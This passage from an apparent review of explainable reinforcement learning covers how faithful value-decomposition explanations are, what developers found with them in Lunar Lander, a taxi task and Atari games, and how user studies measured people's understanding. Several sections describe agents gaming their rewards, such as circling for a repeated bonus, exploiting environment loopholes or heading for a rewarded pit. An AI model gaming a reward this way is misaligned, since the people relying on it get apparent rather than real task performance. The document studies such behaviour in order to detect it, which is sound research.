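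For explanations that rely on a simpler stand-in for the original policy, *ReShap* (2026) defines fidelity as the percentage of states in which both policies choose the same action. This would test a TRD student more directly than its score does, but even policies with high agreement can lead to very different futures. If the student and teacher agree 95% of the time and their disagreements are independent, they have only a 13% chance of agreeing on 40 moves in a row. Many disagreements may be harmless, such as moving left one frame later, but each lowers the percentage as much as a turn towards a cliff.

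*STACHE* (2025) queries the policy directly instead of using a stand-in. For a given state, it finds the connected group of neighboring states in which the agent would take the same action, and the smallest changes to the state that would make it act differently. *STACHE* claims 100% fidelity for this method in environments with discrete states, which is plausible because the search records the policy's actual actions. The method shows where a decision would change, but not what the agent expects to follow from it.

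*xSRL* (2024) comes closer to testing the numbers in an explanation. It presents an agent's behavior as a graph with estimates of risk and task progress, and measures how well the estimates match the agent's own values and how well the graph matches the agent's actions. For an agent trained with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, the graph's fidelity to the agent's actions fell to 42.8% when an adversary interfered with the agent. A fidelity score from normal operation may therefore not apply during an attack or a malfunction, when investigators are most likely to need the explanation.

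An operator could detect such a drop by continuing to check explanations after deployment, which is easiest when the explanations predict the agent's own actions. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) trains a policy to perform well and to predict its own actions over the next few steps. The operator can compare each prediction with what the agent does moments later, without a simulator or any known probabilities. Repeated wrong predictions would be a reason to stop relying on the displayed plan, though correct predictions would not show that the plan is safe.

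## What developers have found with these explanations

Developers rarely know the true values of the quantities an explanation estimates. They can still learn from the explanation if it conflicts with something they know about the task or helps them decide what to investigate next. Most published findings of this kind come from researchers inspecting agents they trained themselves.

### Three findings in Lunar Lander

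Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface that lets experts step through a recorded run. At each step, the user picks two actions and sees their component values, along with the reward difference explanation (RDX) and the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX). One of their test cases was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft by firing its main engine, its left or right engine, or none. A safe landing earns 100 points, a crash loses 100, and firing an engine uses fuel. The agent also receives shaping rewards, which a designer adds to guide learning but which are not part of the real objective. Here they depend on the craft's angle, speed and distance from the landing pad, and on whether its legs touch the ground.

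The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to land safely. The researchers expected the crash penalty to matter more than any other reward when the agents were close to the pad. But in a typical state, the shaping rewards for speed and distance dominated the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) for firing the main engine instead of doing nothing. The explanations for other decisions were similar, so the researchers concluded that shaping rewards almost entirely governed both policies.

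That is a fair description of the individual comparisons, but any competent pilot's RDX might look like this. If the agent can recover from one step of doing nothing, both actions lead to a safe landing and the crash components nearly cancel. A rise in the chance of a crash from 1% to 1.5% would add only half a point to the RDX. The penalty could still have been essential during training. Training an agent without it would test this, but Juozapaitis and colleagues don't report doing so.

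Researchers at Sony AI found a similar pattern with a different learning algorithm, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agent sets its engines on a continuous scale, so there is no short list of actions to compare in pairs. They therefore measured each component's influence, which is how much the direction and size of the next adjustment to the action would change without that component:

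I_c(s) = λ ‖∇_a Q(s, a) − ∇_a Q_¬c(s, a)‖

Here ∇_a is the slope with respect to the action, Q_¬c is the total without component c, and λ is a fixed step size. Since the total is a weighted sum, the difference between the two slopes is the slope of component c's weighted value. A component can therefore be very large and have no influence if its expected value is the same for every action.

On average over ten training runs, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout, which the researchers call a possible overreliance. The crash penalty's influence started high and then fell. This fits the idea that the penalty matters most while the agent is still learning not to crash. If so, its absence from a later MSX is weak evidence that it is unimportant.

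The HRA agent never learned to land. It flew out of the frame or toppled over and fell, and its policy got worse as training went on. Before one crash, the RDX showed that doing nothing instead of firing the main engine would save fuel and reduce the penalties for speed and instability. Juozapaitis and colleagues infer that the agent ended its flights early to avoid further penalties.

The other two agents landed safely with the same rewards, so the fault lay in HRA's rule of learning each reward component as if it were the only one. This comparison supports the diagnosis better than the chart does. A developer who saw only the chart would probably blame the reward, and might raise the crash penalty or reduce the fuel penalty.

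Some of HRA's component values were also clearly wrong, with hugely positive values for rewards that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues attributed this to Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the network's weights. Its adaptive step size can push an estimate slightly above zero early in training. The estimate then becomes part of the learning targets for other states, which can amplify the error. Nobody would have noticed the error by looking only at the totals. Retraining with another optimizer would have tested this explanation, but they don't report that either.

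The Sony researchers saw a milder version of the same error. After their agent had learned to land, its crash value drifted back and forth across zero. Forcing the value to stay negative made the predictions easier to interpret but did not change how well the agent learned to land. An estimate with an impossible sign must be wrong, but the error may not affect the agent's behavior. Checking the sign also misses some errors, since a crash value of −1 passes even if the true value is −40.

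### Diagnoses that led to a repair

The Sony researchers also compared each component's predicted value in Lunar Lander with the reward the agent later collected. The predictions mostly matched, but the landing value went flat near the end of an episode when it should have kept changing. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward, and the agent's observations stay constant during the wait. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 100-point reward is worth 61 points when it is fifty steps away and 99 when it is one step away, but the agent could not tell these moments apart.

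The developers gave the agent an extra input that records how long the craft has been still, and its predictions after touchdown improved markedly. The diagnosis implied that this change would help, so the improvement supports the diagnosis more strongly than a plausible reading of a chart would.

The other repair changed the agent's behavior. In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a simulated two-legged robot has to cross difficult ground. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the agent's predicted forward progress was close to zero. The researchers inferred that the penalty was discouraging the robot from trying to walk, since random movements are far more likely to cause a fall than a step forward.

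To test this, the researchers started training with a weight of 0.01 on the falling penalty and raised it gradually to 1. Across ten trials, the robot made significantly more forward progress during the first 200,000 training updates than robots trained with a constant weight. This is close to a full test, because they changed the part of the reward identified in the explanation and measured the behavior, but they don't report reducing another penalty for comparison. A developer might also have guessed the cause from a video of the robot standing still, so the result shows that the diagnosis was useful but not that it required a decomposition.

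### When the taxi refuels

Ruggeri and colleagues used temporal policy decomposition (TPD) to inspect the policy of their simulated taxi, which has to deliver a passenger before its fuel runs out. They compared two states that differ only in the fuel level:

| Event | Fuel level 10 | Fuel level 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Refueling | Possible | Likely within steps 4 to 12 |
| Pickup | Around steps 4 to 5 | Around steps 18 to 23 |
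| Drop-off | Around steps 9 to 11 | Around steps 23 to 29 |
| Running out of fuel | Possible at step 10 | Less likely, at step 27 |

Developers infer that the policy has learned a fuel threshold, because the taxi refuels first at level 9 but goes straight for the passenger at level 10. This inference is fairly secure because nothing else differs between the two states, but it covers only one starting square, and the threshold is probably different elsewhere. Since the policy is stored as a table, a developer could look up the thresholds for the other squares.

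Ruggeri and colleagues attribute the remaining chance of refueling at level 10 to traffic, saying that the taxi heads for the gas station if it gets stuck early on. The displayed probabilities can't establish this, because they don't show which events happen on the same journey. But if the policy always takes the same action in the same state, traffic is the simulation's only source of chance, so only traffic could make some journeys include a refueling stop.

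A rough calculation explains the threshold. The published timings imply that the direct journey takes eight moves, so a taxi with ten units of fuel can be delayed twice and still arrive, and a taxi with nine can be delayed once. If the taxi never turned back, it would run out of fuel on 7% of journeys with ten units and 23% with nine. At 100 points per failure, the expected penalty is 7 or 23 points. Refueling first delays the drop-off by about 14 steps and loses about a point per step, so it is worthwhile with nine units but not with ten.

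Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that a designer could use such explanations to adjust the failure penalty and encourage refueling at level 10, but they didn't try it. By the same rough calculation, the threshold should move once the penalty reaches about 200 points. A developer could check this by retraining the taxi with penalties above and below that.

In another state, they compared moving south, which the policy prefers, with moving east. After a move south, the taxi most likely picks up its passenger at step 2 and drops them off at step 7, without refueling. It also has about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. The timings imply a journey of six moves on six units of fuel, so a single delay would make the taxi run out. Under the simulation's rules, the chance of at least one delay in six moves is 47%, which is close to the 50% estimate.

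After a move east, the taxi no longer has enough fuel for the journey and has to refuel first. The risk of running out is about the same as after a move south, but it comes one step sooner. South's cumulative expected reward therefore moves ahead at step 5 and loses that lead at step 6. The longer route and the refueling stop cause the lasting difference, and by step 29 south is clearly ahead.

An operator who saw only the Q-values would know that south is better than east, but not that going south still fails on about half of all journeys. That failure rate may matter more to the person deciding whether to send the taxi at all.

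### Expected rewards in Atari games

Towers and colleagues inspected the lists that temporal reward decomposition (TRD) produces for individual game screens. The lists showed expected rewards every 8 to 9 steps in Space Invaders, about every 15 in Breakout, and about every three in Ms. Pac-Man. They point out that this rhythm makes sense because an agent can only shoot aliens or break bricks periodically. The match is reassuring, but the researchers already knew this about the games. A network that had learned the usual rhythm of Space Invaders without using information about the aliens on the screen might produce a very similar list.

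They also made separate saliency maps for individual entries in the list, using a gradient-based method, GradCAM. On one Breakout screen, the ball was most important for the reward one step ahead, while the bricks were more important for the reward 40 steps ahead. A player would expect this, since the ball's present position soon stops mattering. A screen from the middle of an episode showed the same pattern. On a screen from the end of an episode, however, the ball was important for the distant reward but not for the near one. Towers and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

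Developers compared firing with doing nothing in Seaquest, where the player shoots from a submarine. Firing brought a reward soon, doing nothing brought one slightly later, and after that the rewards for the two actions converged. They infer that an agent that doesn't fire will probably do so a moment later, so the reward is delayed and not lost. But this pattern is likely in any game where a brief delay does little harm, because the comparison has the agent depart from its policy for only one step. A case where the target escapes during that step would be more informative. It should show an early reward for firing and no matching later reward for waiting.

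### From a reading to a test

In each of these cases, a display made some fact about an agent visible, but the cases don't show how often a developer would find or miss such a fact. The researchers picked the states, knew the environments well and read the charts themselves, and they mostly didn't compare their results with those of someone who used only videos, training logs and source code. We can't tell whether three discoveries in Lunar Lander is a good result without knowing how many faults the agents had. Some discoveries may also be false alarms, since the agents that seemed to rely too much on shaping rewards still landed safely.

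Research on saliency maps shows that plausible interpretations can be badly wrong. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and found that only three came with further experimental evidence. They then ran their own experiments, changing the state of a game and checking whether the agent and the map responded as a claim implied.

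A popular claim is that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels, the gaps they have opened in the wall of bricks. Saliency maps highlight a tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognize tunnels, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves, but it became weaker when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left and stronger when they shifted them to the right. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps strongly highlighted the displayed score. Changing the score in various ways harmed the agent's play to very different degrees, yet the score's saliency hardly changed. These experiments suggest that the Breakout interpretation by Towers and colleagues needs the same kind of test, but they don't refute it, because they used types of saliency map other than GradCAM.

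A developer could test several of the earlier inferences in this way. The original papers report none of the following experiments:

| Inference | Change to make | Result if the inference is right |
|---|---|---|
| The crash penalty hardly affects the landing policy | Retrain without the penalty | The agent still lands safely |
| The Space Invaders list predicts hits on the visible aliens | Remove the aliens within range | The next peaks disappear |
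| Distant Breakout rewards depend mainly on the bricks | Rearrange the bricks and leave the ball in place | Distant entries change more than near ones |
| Holding fire in Seaquest only delays a reward | Restore a saved game and block one shot | The agent fires soon afterwards and scores the same |

Even an experiment that changes behavior as expected can leave the cause in doubt. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a project for teaching reinforcement learning, edits one line of a reward function so that an agent earns points for falling into a pit. With a reward of 20, falling into the nearest pit is the optimal policy, and the agent learned it in all ten runs. With a reward of 5, the agent also headed for a pit, although the pit is the best choice only above 7.774 points. The agent had not learned well enough and had settled for a shortcut. *Q-Learning Lab* at first mistook this for reward hacking.

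Component values might not have prevented the mistake. In both cases, they would show the agent expecting more from the pit than from its proper goal. With a reward of 5, this expectation is wrong because the agent underestimates the goal, but its own estimates can't show that. Calculating the optimal policy made it possible to tell the cases apart. In a task too large for that, a developer could train the agent for longer and see whether it still heads for the pit.

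*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping kinds of reward hacking, one in which the reward is flawed and one in which a loophole in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. Reward decomposition seems better suited to flawed rewards. If a racing agent drives in circles to collect the same bonus repeatedly, the bonus component will be suspiciously large. But if the agent has found a gap in a wall, its reward for progress could look like an excellent driver's. A TPD user could ask for the probability that the agent passes through a wall, but would have to think of that possibility first.

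*IR³* also relies on examples that people already know involve reward hacking. To find the features responsible, it measures how much each one adds to the reward in those examples, and it flags a feature if its score is at least two standard deviations above what is typical. This helps a developer locate the fault in the reward, but it doesn't measure whether the display would have exposed the hacking in the first place.

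### Scoring explanations by the repairs they lead to

Controlled comparisons can measure whether a tool helps people design rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asked people to choose reward functions that would improve a policy. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw an alignment score for each one. Over half of those without the score did no better than chance. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a stricter measure in a study with a real robot arm. People give the robot corrective demonstrations after different kinds of feedback, and the researchers train a reward function on each set of demonstrations and measure how much of the true reward it recovers. Neither study tests a decomposition of an agent's value estimate, but both designs would work for testing one.

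Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose such a test for several kinds of explanation, including reward decomposition. They cite earlier work that planted a fault to test a single method. In a 2021 study by Olson and colleagues, for example, the share of non-experts who identified a flaw in a Space Invaders agent rose from 57% to 90% when they saw altered game states. The new benchmark, EvalXRL, would compare methods on the same set of planted faults. A language model that writes code would get a broken agent and one explanation method, and would try to repair the agent. The score is the share of lost performance that it recovers:

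score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken)

If a fault lowers an agent's performance from 100 to 20 and the repair raises it to 80, the score is 0.75. If the model reaches 70 without any explanation, it scores 0.625, so the method's contribution is only 0.125.

One of the proposed environments is a grid with large treasures worth 10 points and small ones worth 1. The planned faults include clipping all rewards to the same size and lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3. Suppose an agent can take either a large treasure three steps away or a small one a single step away. Its component values would be:

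| Agent | Large treasure | Small treasure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 9.70 | 0.99 | Large |
| Rewards clipped to 1 | 0.97 | 0.99 | Small |
| Discount factor of 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.30 | Small |

The two faulty agents make the same choice, but their component values differ enough to distinguish the faults. A developer can also find a discount factor of 0.3 by reading the training code, which is why comparing results with and without an explanation is important.

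Rachum and colleagues published this design in August 2026, before running a pilot. They acknowledge that an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person, and that planted faults may differ from those in deployed systems. They also predict that, for at least one fault, an explanation will lead to a worse repair than no explanation, because it draws attention to a real symptom rather than the cause. This could happen with one of their planned faults, a data center temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high. The component values would correctly show that the cooling agent expects heavy penalties for overheating, and a developer might lower the penalty instead of fixing the sensor.

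## Experiments with people

Researchers don't often test their explanations of agents on people. Towers and colleagues point out that a survey by Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. The studies of reward decomposition and temporal explanations mostly recruited students or online workers and had them judge agents in simple games. Some asked people to describe how an agent works, and others asked them to predict its next move or identify its goal. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks can be nearly useless for another.

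### Describing an agent

The most detailed of these experiments took place at Oregon State University in 2018. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues first described it in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), and *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it more fully. None of the 124 participants was a computer science student or had taken a course in AI. About half studied engineering, and 78% had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

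They watched an agent control a tank in a game that the researchers had built for the purpose. On each map, the tank had to attack one of the objects around it, such as an enemy fort or a friendly town. It gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. At each of 14 decisions, participants saw the map, predicted the tank's target and gave a reason. Only then did they see what the tank did, along with the explanation for their group:

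- The control group saw no explanation.
- A second group saw saliency maps of the objects that most influenced the agent.
- A third group saw reward bars, which gave the component values of six kinds of reward for each of the four possible targets.
- The last group saw both the maps and the bars.

At the end, all the participants described in writing how the agent worked. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, that it tries to maximize its score, that it attacks enemies rather than friends, and that it prefers large and healthy targets. They added a few points for finer details and subtracted a few for mistakes.

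Only the group given both explanations did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). If the explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about 1 in 200 experiments. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 23 points, while scores within a group typically varied by about 31 points.

The experiment by Anderson and colleagues leaves open whether reward bars help without saliency maps. When they compared everyone who saw bars with everyone who didn't, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012), which works out at about 14 points. The same comparison for the maps gives about 10 points and just misses significance (p = 0.086). With around 31 people in each group, a gap between two groups had to reach about 16 points to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of 14 points from the bars alone. The group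 with both explanations also saw four rows of saliency maps, while the group with only maps saw one.

Much of the bars' benefit may come from one general idea, that the agent tries to maximize its score. Of the 46 people who wrote this, 36 had seen the bars and 10 had not. At 25 points each, that difference would account for about 10 points of the bars' 14-point advantage. The idea is correct, but it is true of almost any reinforcement learning agent, so it reveals little about this one.

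The bars also exposed a fault in the agent. The researchers had trained it with drSARSA, whose component values include the penalties from random moves during training. The bars therefore showed large expected losses for harming friendly forts, even when the tank was about to attack an enemy. Yet after training, the tank never attacked a friend if it had another option. Only eight of the 62 participants who saw the bars mentioned this excessive caution, and no one else did.

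The eight correct answers are encouraging for someone auditing an agent, because the inflated penalties were part of the agent's calculation and could affect its choices. The participant with the highest score worked out that the agent had come to place a positive value on its own destruction, because surviving longer would give it more chances to harm its allies. A video of the tank attacking a large fort would not have shown that reason.

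### Mental load and the next move

After the last decision, participants rated the work on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with 21-point scales. People who had seen reward bars reported about half a standard deviation more mental demand than those who had seen only saliency maps (p = 0.007). The group with both explanations felt more time pressure than the separate effects of the bars and the maps combined. They had eight minutes for most decisions, but the screen held 24 bars, each with five saliency maps.

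Reading the explanations didn't reliably help people predict the tank's next move. At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. At decision 6, a control participant correctly expected the tank to attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the tank's own health, the friend-or-enemy map and the targets' health, and made the wrong prediction.

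Anderson and colleagues conclude that too much information overwhelmed people. This fits the mental load ratings, but the predictions are weak evidence for it. If the explanations had no effect, each of the four groups would be the least accurate on three or four of the 14 decisions by chance. Every group, including the control group, was the most accurate several times, and no group improved over the session.

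The bars probably did help at three decisions, all with an enemy tank on the map. At each of these, both groups with bars did better than both groups without them. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, and none of the six kinds of reward covered tanks, which would explain why. Most people expected the agent to defend a friendly city from the tank. At decision 4, only 19 people correctly predicted that it wouldn't, and about two-thirds of them had seen reward bars. One would expect the bars to help here, because they show what the agent gains from each target, and a person looking at the map would tend to assume that a threatening tank is worth attacking.

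However, the bars drew attention away from the map. People who saw only the bars mentioned the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups when explaining their predictions. Many tried to guess which bars would appear next and then inferred the action from that guess. This can work if the guess is good, but predicting the bars is harder than predicting the action, because the bars are themselves predictions of future reward.

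### Ranking an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues gave online workers the narrower task of judging which of two rewards an agent prioritized. The researchers trained four agents in a highway simulation, with different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. They trained three more in Ms. Pac-Man, with different weights on normal pills, power pills, blue ghosts and dying. For each pair of rewards, participants could choose either one or say that the agent was indifferent, so a guess had a one-in-three chance of being right.

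After removing careless and very quick responses, the researchers had 127 participants for the highway and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. Some groups saw the most important moments according to the HIGHLIGHTS method, and others saw randomly chosen ones. In each condition, one group watched short videos, and the other saw still images with reward bars.

The bars significantly improved the rankings in both environments (p between 0.014 and 0.018 in the highway simulation, and always below 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man), although the people who saw them had no video. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, where people without bars did better with important moments than with random ones (p = 0.002). For people with bars, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall.

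Septon and colleagues suggest that the combination may still help when an agent's preferences are close. They give two examples, one with a highway agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and one with a Ms. Pac-Man agent that valued blue ghosts slightly more than normal pills. The table shows how often people identified the stronger preference:

| What participants saw | Speed over lane changes | Blue ghosts over normal pills |
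|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

In the highway task, the best group was right about half the time, but its lead over the group shown bars and random moments was well within the statistical uncertainty. In Ms. Pac-Man, no group did better than the 33% expected from guessing. Random moments without bars seem to have misled people, probably because an agent eats many more pills than ghosts whatever it prefers.

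The agents learned their component values with HRA, so a long bar for speed shows how much speed reward the car could collect if it maximized only that reward. The bars can still rank the rewards correctly, but they don't predict what the car will do.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the size of a reward doesn't determine an agent's preference, because pills are much more common than ghosts. The researchers therefore decided what each agent preferred by observing its actions and Q-values over several full games. The participants' reward bars came from the same Q-values, so if HRA overstated a component, the error could appear in both the explanation and the answers counted as correct. The experiment shows that people can read a ranking off reward bars, but not that the ranking is true of the agent's policy.

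Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars may have suited their task too well, since the bars display almost exactly what participants were asked about. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) combined the bars with a second explanation, which shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Either explanation alone helped people identify preferences better than chance, and the two together did significantly better. But when the displayed moments were merely common ones, neither explanation alone reliably beat guessing, probably because, as in Seaquest, a single different action often changes little.

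### Identifying a goal

In October 2025, Towers and colleagues published the only one of these experiments to include temporal reward decomposition (TRD). They trained a separate Ms. Pac-Man agent for each of four goals:

- Eating dots, with 1 point for each dot.
- Eating energy pills and ghosts, with 1 point for each.
- Surviving, with half a point for every time step alive.
- Losing a life, with a penalty of half a point for every time step alive.

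The last goal makes no sense to a human player, but a badly written reward function could easily produce it. The 100 online participants saw a game screen and an explanation, and chose the goal they thought the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, for a total of 400 answers per kind.

People chose the right goal 53.0% of the time with dataset similarity videos, which show what the agent did after a similar moment in the past. They were right 34.9% of the time with TRD summaries, which gave the expected rewards for the next 40 steps in a chart and in words. The figure was 28.7% with descriptions of the agent's next action and 22.5% with saliency maps. Random guessing would give 25%.

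TRD's advantage over guessing came mostly from one goal. People were right 50.5% of the time about the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals, which they had to tell apart by the size and frequency of the rewards.

The lists contained enough information for participants to do much better. A participant who noticed only whether the rewards were positive or negative could have recognized the agent whose goal was to lose a life every time and guessed among three goals for the others, which would be right 50% of the time on average. One who also knew the reward functions could have looked for half a point at every step, which would suggest survival, or frequent rewards of one point, which would suggest dots. The low score therefore reflects both what the explanation left out and how hard it was for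 these participants to use. Several said that the task or the explanations had confused them.

Participants who saw next-action descriptions did well on only one goal, survival, where they scored 46.5%. But they chose survival for 36% of all next-action questions, so they would have scored about 36% on that goal even if they had ignored the explanations. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Participants who saw which parts of the screen mattered to the network apparently made up a reason why a player would look there, usually the wrong one.

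The videos may have succeeded partly because they showed several seconds of play, which is often enough to see whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing ghosts. The experiment had no group that watched ordinary recordings of the same agent, so we can't tell how much of the 53% came from finding a similar moment and how much came from seeing the agent move. This matters to a company choosing an explanation tool, because an ordinary recording needs no special method.

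### Putting the sources of reward into words

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) aimed to explain agents' choices without charts. Alongside the agent, the researchers train a model called an influence predictor for each source of reward. When a user asks why the agent didn't take another action, the system simulates both paths, compares the influences along them and fills in a sentence template to produce an explanation such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer."

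For each source of reward c, the influence predictor learns from this rule:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max_a′ U_c(s′, a′)

The rule uses the size of the reward, regardless of its sign, and models the agent as seeking more of it. For the stairs, the predictor therefore measures how quickly the agent could fall down them if it tried. With the discount factor of 0.5 used in the first experiment, a one-point danger has an influence of 1 if the agent can reach it on its next move and 0.25 if it needs three moves, even if the agent would never go there. The number behind "I fear falling" is thus closer to a measure of distance than to the estimate of risk that the phrase suggests.

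The first experiment had 81 participants, who watched an agent cross a small grid to a green square. Some objects on the grid were dangerous, but nobody told the participants which. They first had to guess whether the agent would go up or down. The system then decided which objects were dangerous in such a way that the guess was always wrong, so everyone had something to learn. They saw an explanation and made two more predictions:

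| Explanation | Participants | Both predictions right |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 21 | 86% |
| Average Q-values of the two paths | 21 | 67% |
| Map of the agent's values for each square | 19 | 63% |
| None | 20 | 55% |

Experiential explanations did significantly better than no explanation. They did not do significantly better than the other two kinds of explanation, and their lead over the Q-values was only four people.

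The second experiment, with 96 people, used a survival game in which the agent had to collect a diamond. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. The share of the experiential group that correctly predicted the agent's choice rose from 41% before any explanation to 72% on a new question afterwards. It stayed at 28% in the group that saw the agent's value estimates and fell from 38% to 34% in the group that received no explanation. The experiential group was also significantly better at ranking the factors that influenced the agent.

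Experiential explanations produced some of the clearest gains in this literature, but the comparison favors them because they name the dangerous objects and a pair of Q-values doesn't. A participant who reads that the blue squares are dangerous has learned a fact about the game, and would probably predict the next route well without learning anything about the agent's calculation. A control group that received a plain list of the rewards would have separated the effect of knowing the game from the effect of understanding the agent.

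Alabdulkarim and colleagues also checked how well the influence predictors matched the agent. When they added the positive influences and subtracted the negative ones, the result matched the agent's actual action in 72% of cases in the first environment and 73% in the second. In the first, agreement rose above 90% where the influences were strong. But in more than a quarter of cases in each environment, the influences favored a different action, which could mislead an investigator looking at a single decision.

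### Confidence and measured accuracy

After each answer, the participants in the Ms. Pac-Man goal experiment rated their confidence. The next table counts "confident" and "very confident" answers together, and also shows how well people thought each explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Rated understanding |
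|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset similarity video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| TRD summary | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next-action description | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Confident people were somewhat more likely to be right when the explanation was a video. With the other explanations, they were about as likely to be right as everyone else. "Very confident" answers based on next-action descriptions were correct only 21% of the time, and people who felt sure of their reading of a TRD summary were wrong in nearly two cases out of three.

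Ranking the explanations by their ratings would also put them in the wrong order. People rated next-action descriptions almost as highly as the videos, although their accuracy with those descriptions was close to chance. They rated TRD lowest, although it led to the second most accurate answers. A developer who relied on a satisfaction survey would probably drop TRD and keep the next-action descriptions. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to read, and people may mistake that ease for understanding the goal.

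Other experiments also found that explanations can improve people's understanding without getting better ratings. In the highway study by Septon and colleagues, reward bars made people more accurate but no more confident or satisfied. In the survival game, experiential explanations were rated about the same as the alternatives, despite the large difference in accuracy. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested game images altered so that an agent would choose differently. The images helped people understand the agents' strategies but left them dissatisfied, and some complained about visual flaws.

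Ratings and performance sometimes agree. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) evaluated its explanations both by correct answers to prediction questions and by ratings. Participants rated the new explanations higher than the baseline on every quality measure, even though they were more complex. But a reader can't tell from ratings alone whether they match performance, as they did here, or diverge from it, as they did for the next-action descriptions.

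Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation. They warn that ratings may depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them. They would keep ratings, which are useful for finding out what people prefer. An operator who finds a display unpleasant may stop looking at it, and an accuracy test with paid participants wouldn't reveal that.

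Response time is an objective measure and easy to record, but Gyevnar and Towers call it very noisy. In the goal experiment, correct and incorrect answers took about equally long for three of the four explanations. With the fourth, next-action descriptions, people took longer over their correct answers, perhaps because they had to imagine how a single move could serve each goal.

### Why the results differ

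The tank experiment contains a neat example of how describing an agent differs from predicting it. One of the four ideas that earned full marks was that the agent prefers large, healthy targets. At decision 6, however, it attacked the enemy with the lowest health. The participant who predicted wrongly there gave as one of her reasons that the agent attacks enemies with more health. By the researchers' own scoring, this was a good description of the agent in general, and it led to the wrong answer in that case. (A rule that holds most of the time can do this in any domain, but a person who has just read a long explanation may be more inclined to apply it.)

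A description of an agent's next action lets everyone predict that action, because the description states it, but people who read one identified the agent's goal little better than by guessing. Knowing the goal isn't enough to predict the next move either. An agent whose goal is to survive might move left to avoid a ghost or right to reach an energy pill, and an observer would need to know how it estimates the danger of each move.

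The success of reward bars in the priority-ranking task is compatible with their mixed record in the tank experiment because the tasks were different. In the ranking task, participants had to identify the larger component, which the bars showed. To predict the tank's next target, participants had to guess the bars for a map they had not seen before, add them up for four targets and compare the totals. TRD's poor result is also weak evidence about whether it could help an engineer find out *when* an agent expects a penalty, since nobody in the experiment had to answer that question.

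Understanding an agent better may not lead to a better decision about it. In *GANterfactual-RL*, people who understood the agents' strategies better were no better at choosing a suitable agent for a task. That choice is closer to the one a buyer or regulator has to make, and it also requires predicting, from what the agent values, how well it will perform under given conditions.

Gyevnar and Towers propose separate tests for these abilities. They note that predicting single actions has limited practical value when an agent takes hundreds or thousands of them, and suggest also asking people to predict its next subgoal, such as crossing the nearest bridge. But researchers have no agreed way to determine an agent's true subgoal, so they would have to label the answers by hand. Gyevnar and Towers also propose asking people which change to the situation would make the agent act differently. Researchers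 can get the correct answer from the policy itself, which makes this a good test for an engineer who has to know where a controller's behavior changes.

### From students and online workers to operators

The participants in these experiments differ from clinicians and plant operators in ways that could change the results in either direction. Domain knowledge should make implausible component values easier to spot. A physician who sees a large expected benefit from a drug the patient cannot tolerate has reason to distrust the rest of the chart, while a student watching an invented tank game has nothing to compare the numbers with.

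But experienced people may also gain less. In the tank experiment, among participants without reward bars, those with a background in gaming or engineering gave better descriptions than the others. Among participants with bars, that advantage was small or absent. Novices may have learned something from the bars that experienced players could work out for themselves. If so, studies with novices would overstate the benefit for experts. In the goal experiment, however, Towers and colleagues found that no single characteristic, including prior knowledge of AI or of Ms. Pac-Man, reliably predicted how well people did.

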